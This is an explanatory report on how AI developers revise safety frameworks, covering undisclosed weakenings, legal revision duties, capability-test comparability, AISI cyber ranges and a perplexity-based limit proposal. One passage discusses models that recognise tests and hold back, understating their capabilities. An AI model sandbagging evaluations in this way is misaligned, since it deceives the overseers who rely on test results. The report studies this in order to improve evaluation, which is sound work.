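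Another of Anthropic's justifications, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because a crossing could require very costly safeguards or even a pause. If this incentive influenced its judgement, some earlier "not crossed" findings were too favourable, and a crossing declared under version 3.0 might partly reflect greater candour. Anthropic did adopt the costly ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 without proof that they were necessary, so the incentive was not decisive in that case. It may have mattered more at the higher levels, where the safeguards would have cost much more.

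Mowshowitz is more critical, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument that its models are safe but also decides what counts as one. He calls the resulting evaluations "vibes-based" and expects Anthropic to change its standards to suit itself. Anthropic has also dropped the fixed increase in effective compute that used to trigger a full assessment. It now publishes a new analysis if it determines that a model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, so it has more freedom to rely on an old finding.

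Mowshowitz also asks how a report every three to six months can keep up with a new model every two months. This objection is weaker, because Anthropic still publishes system cards with its models and must analyse significantly more capable models between reports. The cards still provide a series of findings on individual models, although the standard of proof behind those findings has changed.

The standard of proof may also have changed before the new policy took effect. In an earlier post, Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic was already relying mostly on arguments it found reasonable when it assessed Opus 4.6, two weeks before version 3.0 came into force. If so, the February 2026 findings under version 2.2 are closer to later findings, and harder to compare with those from early 2025, than a reader would expect from the version numbers.

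Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. In version 3.4, it concedes that one company's view of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and argues that third parties should ultimately decide which safety arguments are adequate. Its policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time. According to Mowshowitz, the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, and he thought it should at least do so for the next.

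## How much of each revision developers disclose

Working out how a revision affected a finding usually requires comparing two versions of a framework. Most people instead rely on the developer's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, so they can correct for a changed rule only if the developer mentions it. *Silent Revision*, a September 2026 study by Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, measures how much these accounts leave out.

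### Counting undisclosed changes

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve AI developers' safety frameworks, along with the developers' own accounts of each revision. The main results cover twelve revisions by seven developers.

The study counts commitments, which are statements that bind a developer to a practice at any strength from "must" to "may". Zhu matched each commitment in an older version to its counterpart in the newer one, if there was one, and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Including newly added commitments, the comparison produced 710 entries. A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who is involved, how binding it is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result.

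Zhu then classified each material change by what a reader would learn from the developer's account alone. A change is announced if the reader would know which commitment changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it. For example, Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to doing so at least every twelve, but its changelog mentioned only "adjusting" the schedule to match its legal obligations. A change is silent if the account doesn't identify it at all.

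If a revision has A announced, P partially announced and S silent changes, its two rates are:

strict rate = (P + S) ÷ (A + P + S)

lenient rate = S ÷ (A + P + S)

Developers published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions. xAI made the other four and published no account of them, so they have no disclosure rate.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
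|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 (2024) | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 (2025) | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| All eight with an account | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The lenient rate matters to a reader who only wants to know whether a series of findings has a break. To infer anything by comparing findings from before and after the break, a reader must also know whether the new threshold is harder or easier to reach, and the strict rate is more relevant to that question.

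Both rates depend on how finely Zhu divided the text. If a developer describes a change in general terms and the coder splits the affected passage into three commitments, that one change counts as three partially announced changes. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

### Missing from the OpenAI and Anthropic accounts

OpenAI listed twelve changes with its 2025 framework. It left out that it had weakened a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access", replacing it with a clause that leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. It also left out a new footnote under which a model derived from one below High, for example by fine-tuning, will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

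Anthropic's account of version 2.0 was longer, at about 4,700 words. But according to Zhu, it did not disclose that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause scaling when safety procedures fell behind and instead committed to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Findings stay comparable despite this change because it affects only what Anthropic does after a model crosses a threshold.

Anthropic published a post explaining its reasons for the version 3.0 rewrite. Zhu counts the loss of the unilateral pause commitment as announced because the post discusses it at length. But Anthropic did not mention that it had stopped maintaining a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Version 2.2 covered cyber operations in that list, so someone who read only the post would not learn that the policy had lost its only specific provision for tracking them.

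The account of version 3.0 is more than 14,000 words long but contains only three separately listed items. Google DeepMind described its 2026 revision in 358 words and six items, and had the lowest strict rate in the study, at 48%. Across the eight revisions, the strict rate tended to fall as the number of items rose (a rank correlation of −0.58) and had little relation to length (−0.24). Eight revisions are too few to make these correlations reliable, and Microsoft, which also listed six items, had the highest strict rate, at 86%.

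### Changes to thresholds and tests

Zhu sorted commitments into nine categories. The three in this table affect the rule set most directly.

| Commitments about | Material changes with an account | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which abilities the developer tests for | 28 | 46% | 25% |
| When it must test, and what counts as crossing | 60 | 60% | 18% |
| How it runs the tests | 58 | 72% | 41% |

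The threshold category has the lowest lenient rate of the nine categories. Developers usually say that something about their thresholds or triggers has changed, but in about two-fifths of cases they don't explain what happened to the particular commitment. When Google DeepMind removed the "2x" figure from its threshold for AI research, it described the new definitions as "sharpened" in its announcement. Anthropic announced that it would issue a Risk Report every three to six months but did not mention that it was dropping the fourfold increase in effective compute as a trigger for a full assessment.

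Changes to testing methods, which can break a series even if the threshold's wording stays the same, are harder to notice.

These figures probably undercount changes to thresholds. Zhu's rules exclude sentences that only define terms, and many thresholds are definitions. Zhu did include Google DeepMind's threshold, but the count may omit changes such as OpenAI's move from "all" software to "many" critical systems.

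### Whether developers hide weakenings

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The share was 82% for Anthropic's version 2.0, 93% for its version 3.0 and 94% for OpenAI's 2025 framework. Zhu counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings, but leaving them out only lowers the overall share to 70%. The calculation excludes the 173 new commitments, so a developer that replaces one strict rule with several new ones could appear to have only weakened its framework.

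On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu thinks this fits a theory from organisational sociology that organisations show outsiders a formal structure and say less about departures from it. A competing theory is that changelog writers describe the changes they had in mind and overlook the rest. This would explain why accounts are incomplete, but not why they omit a larger share of weakenings than of strengthenings.

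The difference between weakenings and strengthenings almost disappears on the lenient reading, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings silent. Developers therefore mention both about equally often but are vaguer about weakenings. The difference on the strict reading also comes from companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI. Zhu's figures for those two companies' three revisions add up to 83 of 133 weakenings and 10 of 16 strengthenings silent, or about 62% of each. Sixteen strengthenings are too few to rule out a real difference, but the study gives no reason to think that either company was especially quiet about loosening its rules.

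### What a redline adds

A redline shows every text change between two versions. Anthropic published one for version 2.2 and for each revision since version 3.0, but not for version 3.0 itself. A redline is less useful for a complete rewrite because it would mark almost the whole document, though that is also when readers most need help finding what changed.

Zhu gives revisions with a redline a silent rate of zero, because every change is visible. To check this, Zhu traced the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, which had 61 commitments and five material changes. The redline marked all five. Without it, two of the five would have been silent on the strict reading and one on the lenient reading. One of these concerned which internal models a Risk Report must cover, and so affects whether outsiders see findings about them.

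Anthropic's two accounts of version 3.1 of its policy also differ. The policy's changelog lists three changes, including one to how the company uses internal feedback on Risk Reports. The updates page lists only the other two, although Anthropic promises in the same entry to log future changes in both places.

An earlier case with more serious consequences for readers came in March 2025, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. Its updates page mentioned a new commitment to re-evaluate thresholds but not the removal of the old one. Anthropic explained the removal in the policy's changelog. The article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* later added a clarification that the page did not highlight the change but linked to a redline that discussed it.

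A redline doesn't show which changes matter or why the developer made them. Anthropic's version 3.1 redline marks 15 passages, six of which are editorial, and Anthropic doesn't state the direction of two of the five material changes. A reader still has to work out whether the new threshold is harder to cross. A redline also can't show a change in practice that doesn't alter the text.

### How reliable the figures are

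No human coded the changes independently of Zhu. A Claude model helped with the first round of coding, then did three repeat runs and a blind re-coding, after which Zhu reviewed the disputed entries. Zhu also had two other Claude models code a sample of fifty. All of these models come from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, which is another reason to want human coders.

In the sample, judgements of whether a change was material and which direction it went were more reliable than judgements of whether it was announced. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two models scored 0.94 and 1.00 against Zhu on whether a change was material, and 0.92 on whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment. They scored only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent,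 which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partially announced, which determines the strict rate. In this sample, Zhu's coding gave a strict rate of 58%, and the models' coding gave 52% and 55%. The lenient rate was more sensitive to Zhu's review of the disputed entries, which lowered it from 53% to 30% but moved the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. It is therefore safer to conclude that developers leave roughly half to two-thirds of material changes at least partly unexplained than to rely on either exact rate.

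The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI developers disclose less than, for example, drug companies revising their safety procedures. Zhu also warns against treating omissions as evidence of concealment, because the rates measure only what an outsider could learn, not why the developer left something out.

### Anthropic's separate compliance framework

In December 2025, Anthropic announced a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, written to satisfy California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and other legal requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. The compliance framework sorts models' capabilities into tiers for several risks, including cyberattacks, for which the voluntary policy has no threshold. In March 2026, Anthropic added early tiers for harmful manipulation, a risk close to the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped a year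 earlier.

Anthropic revises the tiers alongside the thresholds in its voluntary policy, but not on the same day. The table matches the two sets of revisions using Zhu's copy of the compliance framework's changelog. Anthropic explicitly ties its July tier change to version 3.4. The June entry mentions versions 3.1 and 3.2 only for changes in terminology, so the other matches are based on dates and descriptions.

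| Responsible Scaling Policy | Compliance framework | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | 1.1, 2 March: tiers revised in all four risk categories | 6 days |
| 3.1, 2 April (AI research) | 1.2, 8 June | 67 days |
| 3.3, 26 May (novel weapons) | 1.2, 8 June | 13 days |
| 3.4, 8 July (AI research) | 2, 24 July | 16 days |

For about two months in the spring, Anthropic may have had two definitions of dangerous AI research capability in force, one voluntary and one legal. Its April finding that Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold dates from this period. Anyone citing that finding as evidence of legal compliance would need to check it against the legal definition.

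Readers can see Anthropic's short descriptions of what changed in its framework but can't compare them with the old wording. By the time Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had withdrawn versions 1, 1.1 and 1.2 from the portal that hosts the framework. A description such as "Revised risk tiers" could therefore mean that the tiers became easier to reach, harder to reach or neither.

Anthropic keeps better records of some other documents. Every version of the Responsible Scaling Policy remains online, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives former goals from the company's safety plan with their original wording and dates. For example, it still lists a goal set in February 2026, to build an automated system for finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards, which the company removed from the plan in October after completing it. The compliance framework's missing versions are a larger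 gap than missing goals would have been, because the framework is the document with legal force.

### Outside monitoring

Zhu counted only developers' own publications, so a change the study counts as silent can still be public knowledge. GovAI, for example, published an analysis of what changed in version 3.0. The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, runs an AI Policy Watchtower that logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. According to Zhu, the Watchtower documents individual cases but does not measure how common they are or whether they tend to weaken the policies.

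This kind of monitoring is especially useful when a developer replaces a file without giving it a new version number, because only someone who saved the old file can see the difference. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most involved trivial corrections, but in March 2025 Meta made two material changes, one of which narrowed the framework to models that exceed the most advanced ones, dropping those that only match them. Another developer, Magic, replaced the test scores it had cited to justify one of its thresholds with those of newer models but didn't change the threshold.

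In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and gave Anthropic's the highest mark, 34%. They also looked at how revisions affected the scores, and found that some commitments appeared to have weakened without clear justification. The changes they listed included Google DeepMind's removal of "2x".

Such scores have the same problem as the findings. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy that the company replaced two months later, and it doesn't apply to version 3.0. Zhu advises researchers to state which version they graded and to regrade the framework after each revision.

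### Legal duties when a framework changes

California and the European Union both regulate how developers revise their frameworks. California's SB 53 (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*) requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If a developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 doesn't define "material modification", so developers have some freedom to decide which revisions need a justification.

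The EU's rules are in the safety and security chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models. Zhu writes that developers that sign the code must include a changelog with each framework update, explaining how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. They must also assess the framework at least every twelve months. Kennedys, another law firm, adds that they must do so sooner if they have reason to believe it is no longer adequate.

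| | California | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every twelve months |
| After a revision | New text and a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | Changelog on how and why; update to the AI Office within five business days |
| A list of every material change | Not required | Not required |
| Old findings restated under the new rules | Not required | Not among the duties on revision |

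The EU's requirement is more useful for comparing findings, because a developer must describe how the framework changed as well as why. But a general description such as "revised thresholds" might satisfy the requirement, and Zhu found that developers already describe about a third of material changes this vaguely. METR (2025) has drafted a template that developers can use to meet both sets of rules, which includes a changelog section.

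Anthropic argued in its December 2025 post that SB 53 would prevent developers from abandoning their commitments "quietly". Zhu's figures don't show this effect so far. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five after it. This is a weak test because the numbers are small and the law may not apply to every document in the study. Anthropic's largest revision was to its voluntary policy. The law does cover Anthropic's compliance framework, which has a changelog but no public record of the earlier texts.

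That missing record could matter in an enforcement case. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Anyone deciding whether Anthropic broke its framework in April 2026 would need the version that applied then, which regulators may be able to obtain but the public can't.

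Neither California's rules on revising a framework nor the EU code's require a developer to judge an older model under a new threshold. In California, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, but not when it only rewrites its framework. Kennedys says developers following the EU code should keep running lighter evaluations at certain points in a model's life, so some older models may get new results after a revision. But a developer can comply with both sets of rules without publishing the old and new results side by side.

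## Ways to keep findings comparable when the rules change

Neither California's rules nor the EU's require developers to restate old findings, so any restatement depends on the developer's choice or on outsiders. The table lists five procedures and what each adds to the four-cell table. The older and newer models are m₁ and m₂, and the older and newer rule sets are r₁ and r₂.

| Procedure | What it needs | What it adds |
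|---|---|---|
| Judge the new model under both rule sets | The old rules, in a form staff can still apply | D(m₂, r₁) |
| Re-judge older models under the new rules | The older models, or tests that link them to newer ones | D(m₁, r₂) |
| Keep an outside test fixed | A tester with access to each new model | A trend in ability, but no cell |
| Use one scale for every model | A shared test set | A trend in ability, but no cell |
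| List each change and its direction | Both texts | Grounds for inferring some missing cells |

### Judging a new model under the old rules as well

The developer keeps an unchanged copy of the old rules, including any internal notes on how staff interpret words like "significant". It then tests the new model, judges the evidence under both the old and new rules, and publishes both findings. Only the finding under the new rules determines which safeguards the model needs, so the developer doesn't have to follow an old rule it now thinks is wrong.

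How much extra work it takes to report a finding under both old and new rules depends on what the developer changed. Suppose a trial shows that a model raises novices' success rate by 35 percentage points, and the developer has just moved its threshold from 30 points to 40. The model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, and reporting the second finding takes only the time to write it up. A new standard of proof adds just as little work, since analysts can apply both standards to one confidence interval. A new baseline adds more because the trial needs another control group, and new tests require running both the old set and the new one.

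The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, compares closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). To keep the results comparable with earlier ones, AISI used 70 of its 96 short cyber tasks and allowed 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. It also ran the comparison with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens. Each open model still matched the same closed models, so this result did not depend on which setup AISI used.

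Developers can reasonably object to doing this for every revision. Anthropic used three wordings of its AI research threshold between February and July 2026, and a company that kept judging models under every old version would soon publish more findings under old versions than under the current one. It could limit the work by judging each model under only one earlier version, such as the one in force a year before.

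A developer might also worry that a "crossed" finding under a threshold it abandoned for good reasons will alarm people. It can publish those reasons next to the finding. A threshold that nobody could apply consistently, such as OpenAI's 2023 reference to exploits for "all" software, is harder to handle. The developer would have to give a finding for each plausible reading, and reporting under the old threshold adds little if those findings differ.

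### Restating old results

Statistical offices often calculate one period's figure under both the old and new methods, then use the ratio to restate other periods. The World Bank's 2025 poverty revision shows how well this can work. It raised the count for 2022 from about 713 million people to 838 million, a ratio of 838 ÷ 713 ≈ 1.175. Multiplying the old 2024 figure of 692 million by this ratio gives about 813 million, which is about 0.5% below the published revised figure of 817 million.

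The method works here because the revision had nearly the same proportional effect in both years. It could do much worse for a single country, or for a year when far more people lived just above the old line. A second year of overlap is useful mainly for checking whether the proportional effect is stable.

A linking factor can't convert a yes-or-no finding to a new scale, because multiplying 0 by any factor still gives 0. Developers can restate old findings under the new rules only if they keep the scores and other evidence behind those findings.

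### Linking tests through shared questions

Educational testers link two editions of an exam by putting some of the same questions in both. A common approach places people and questions on one scale. If a is a person's ability and d is a question's difficulty, the chance p of a correct answer is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − d)), which is the same as ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − d.

The same method can estimate how a retired AI model would have done on a task created after it was retired. Suppose the old and new tests share a task with difficulty 0. The older model solves it in 50% of attempts, so its ability is also 0. The newer model solves it in 88% of attempts, and since ln(0.88 ÷ 0.12) ≈ 2, its ability is about 2. If the newer model then solves a new task half the time, that task's difficulty is also about 2. The older model's expected success rate on the new task is 1 ÷ (1 + e²) ≈ 12%.

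Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses this kind of statistical model in its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks even though no single AI model has taken all of them. The method assumes that one underlying ability explains performance on every task. If a new AI model has improved at writing code but not at planning, a shared coding task will give a misleading link to a planning task. Using several varied shared tasks makes this problem easier to notice.

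Linking also doesn't work when a model always succeeds or always fails. At a 100% success rate, p ÷ (1 − p) has a zero in the denominator, and the model's ability could be anything above a certain level. Testers therefore have to introduce harder tasks while some models still get mixed results on both the old tasks and the new ones.

### Retired models, trials and models that recognise tests

Reassessing an older model directly is more reliable than estimating its result, and developers have sometimes done it. OpenAI ran older models on its new network test in 2025, and Anthropic argued in 2026 that its earlier "not crossed" findings would still hold under the new wording of its higher weapons threshold.

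A developer can rerun a retired model if it has kept the weights, but outsiders lose access when the company withdraws a closed model. Open-weight models are more dependable because, as AISI points out, their providers can't change or withdraw them once people have copies. Testers could keep a few as permanent reference models and run them on every new test. The main weakness is that open models lag behind closed ones. AISI found that the best open models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, so they might fail the hardest new tests completely and be no help in comparing old and new results at the top of the scale.

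A model's name may not identify it precisely enough, either. AISI tested two checkpoints (saved versions) of Claude Mythos Preview within about a month. The first completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the second in 6 of 10. If both had the same true success rate, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation that the earlier one had failed to complete, so some of the improvement was probably real. A developer that reassesses Mythos Preview needs to say which checkpoint it used.

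A developer that retests an old model under new rules also needs to say which tools it gave the model. Testing with today's tools shows what an attacker could do with the model now, while testing with the tools of the model's time shows what the developer would have found if it had used the new rules from the start. Forecasters who want to measure progress between two models need both to be tested with the same tools.

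Repeating human trials is much harder. Suppose 55% of novices succeed at a laboratory task with the older model and 65% with the newer one. A trial needs about 370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. A company that releases a model every couple of months can't realistically do this for each revision. Keeping each participant's data from past trials would at least let staff reassess the results under a new threshold or standard of proof.

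Models that recognise tests cause a different kind of error. If newer models are better at noticing tests and sometimes hold back, the error grows from one model to the next, so it doesn't cancel out in a comparison as a constant error would. For example, if two models can each solve 60% of a set of tasks but the newer one solves only 45% when tested, the comparison will show a decline that never happened. Judging the model under two sets of rules doesn't help, because both findings rely on the same distorted evidence. The best available precaution is to report how often each model appeared to suspect a test, and to treat a low score from a model that did as a lower bound on its capability.

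### The UK institute's network tests

An outside test can produce comparable results across policy revisions if the tester keeps the tasks, the budget and the scoring the same. AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into, come close to this. The best known is The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Models may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

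The May results in the table come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the December results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The number of runs comes from Mathur.

| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
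| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The results on each range are easy to compare, except that the number of attempts is small. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), published in early May, reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in only 2 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, a difference of one success is weak evidence.

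Comparing across ranges is harder. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route that AISI planted for the model to find, and its defences are stronger. To link results from the two, AISI would need a model that solves each range on some attempts but not all. Sol never solved Zero Energy and the two Astra models always did, so none of them qualifies. Mythos Preview might, and AISI expects to test other companies' models on Zero Energy. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* already describes the Astra models as far better than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths, which is very plausible, but the results it cites come from two different ranges.

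Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt.

A saturated test can still distinguish between models if the tester records more than success or failure. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, a difference that the success rates don't show.

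The series will soon have another break. AISI plans to correct the setup error that gave the models extra access, and Mathur reports that the next version will have stronger isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. If AISI runs GPT-6 Astra on the new version too, readers can see how much the changes affect the results.

### Time horizons

AISI also uses its short cyber tasks to estimate each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete with a given reliability. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. At 80% reliability, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI can keep using this scale when it adds new tasks, provided it measures their length in the same way.

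In February 2026, AISI estimated that the best models' horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown about 5.9-fold a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or about 2.8-fold growth a year. Leaving out any single model changed the February estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not yet tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump.

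METR's horizons for software tasks show a similar pace. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. The two organisations used different tasks, so their agreement makes it less likely that the trend comes from a quirk of one test set.

AISI acknowledges that its limit of 2.5 million tokens understates what models can do. Recent models gain more than older ones from a larger token budget, so a fixed cap probably makes progress look slower than it is. But without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks, which would take an expert up to 12 hours, on every attempt.

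### Why a stable score still needs a threat model

A fixed test shows whether ability has grown, but two models with the same score can pose very different risks. On AISI's short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic can monitor how people use Opus 4.6, ban users or withdraw the model. Nobody can do this for every copy of GLM-5.2, and anyone with the weights can remove its safeguards. The scores don't measure this difference, but a threat model would include it because it affects how an attacker could cause harm.

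The Zero Energy results leave several similar gaps. AISI turned off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security staff to respond. The models only had to recover one administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. AISI did not measure how much they could help a human attacker, the central question for any threshold based on uplift. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

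To turn a score on a fixed test into a finding, someone has to judge which attackers would have the model, which targets they would choose and how those targets would respond. These judgements change as defences and safeguards change. Outside tests are most useful as a check on developers' findings. If a developer reports that an earlier model crossed a threshold and a later one did not, even though the later model does much better on a fixed test, the developer should have to explain why.

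### Perplexity as a common scale

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. This scale involves no attackers or tasks. He wants the industry to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each limit only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

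A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a text of N tokens, the log-perplexity is

L = −(1 ÷ N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ),

where p(tokenᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

OpenAI measures this on base models, before the training that turns them into assistants. The test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The perplexities in the table assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is conventional.

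| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later OpenAI model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further major abilities, not yet known |

The proposal has advantages for comparisons over time. OpenAI gives GPT-3.5's score on its current test set, which in effect restates an old result on a newer measure. The measure can also stay in use after one set of questions becomes too easy. A base model only predicts text, so there is less reason to expect it to hold back than when it has to carry out a suspicious-looking task.

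Pachocki lists four problems himself. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It misses progress outside pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), especially the gains from having a model reason step by step. Developers use different training data and test sets, so their scores are hard to compare. And nobody knows how low the score can go, because part of any text is unpredictable.

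The unknown floor matters a lot for setting a limit. Suppose a model improves from 0.76 to 0.70. If the floor is 0.60, the avoidable error falls 38%, from 0.16 to 0.10. If the floor is 0.30, it falls only 13%, from 0.46 to 0.40. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor, so equal steps on the scale would not mean equal gains in ability.

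The most serious problem with replacing capability thresholds with this scale is progress outside pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports publishing the figures but points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same score. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. During the same years, OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low for biological and chemical risk and later treated ChatGPT agent as High. A limit based only on perplexity would probably have missed that change. It would also give developers a reason to seek new abilities through methods that don't change the score.

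OpenAI's leaders seem to accept that perplexity alone is not enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes using it "alongside other evaluations". Its first criterion for further progress is how well people can monitor the models.

### Comparing perplexity between companies

Microsoft has shown one way to compare scores between companies. With OpenAI's permission, it tested the base version of its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's test set and reported 0.819, close to the score of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are directly comparable because the two companies' models also use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

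Log-perplexity scores would not be comparable between models with different tokenizers. Suppose model A has a log-perplexity of 0.80 and its tokens average 4 bytes of text, while model B scores 0.90 with tokens of 5 bytes. Model B predicts the same text better, even though model A has the lower score. Dividing each score by the bytes per token, and by ln 2 to convert to bits, gives 0.80 ÷ (4 × 0.693) ≈ 0.29 bits per byte for A and 0.90 ÷ (5 × 0.693) ≈ 0.26 for B. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests reporting bits per byte for this reason. The issue could also affect comparisons within OpenAI's own series, since OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and, as Mowshowitz notes, may not have corrected for this.

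A shared scale also needs a shared test set that no company has trained on, and someone to check the results. A company could lower its perplexity score by training on text that resembles the test, without making its model more capable in general. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that he set no first limit or date.

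The main objection to publishing the figures is secrecy. Pachocki acknowledges that they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thinks the need for shared safety measures is more urgent. Anthropic may also face a legal obstacle. Mowshowitz explains that the company is in a restricted period after its stock market listing until 14 December, and that investors could ask why a newly published figure was not in its filing. Both objections are weaker for a relative series, in which a company reports only how much each model improved on the previous one.

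### Listing each change and its direction

The cheapest procedure requires no new tests. When a developer revises a framework, it could list every threshold and state whether the new line is harder to cross, easier or neither. This would also show which past findings need another look:

| New line | Old findings that carry over | Old findings to judge again |
|---|---|---|
| Harder | "Not crossed" | "Crossed" |
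| Easier | "Crossed" | "Not crossed" |
| Neither | None | All |

For example, when Anthropic made its AI research threshold harder to cross in July 2026, it could have written that every "not crossed" finding under the previous wording still held. The only open question would then have been whether a newer model that did not cross the new threshold would have crossed the old one.

Zhu proposes making such lists compulsory through an "enumeration duty". A developer would have to list each material change to a commitment, and the direction of that change, in a form readers can check against the text. Zhu argues that readers need the list to see what changed in a framework, because a justification only explains why it changed.

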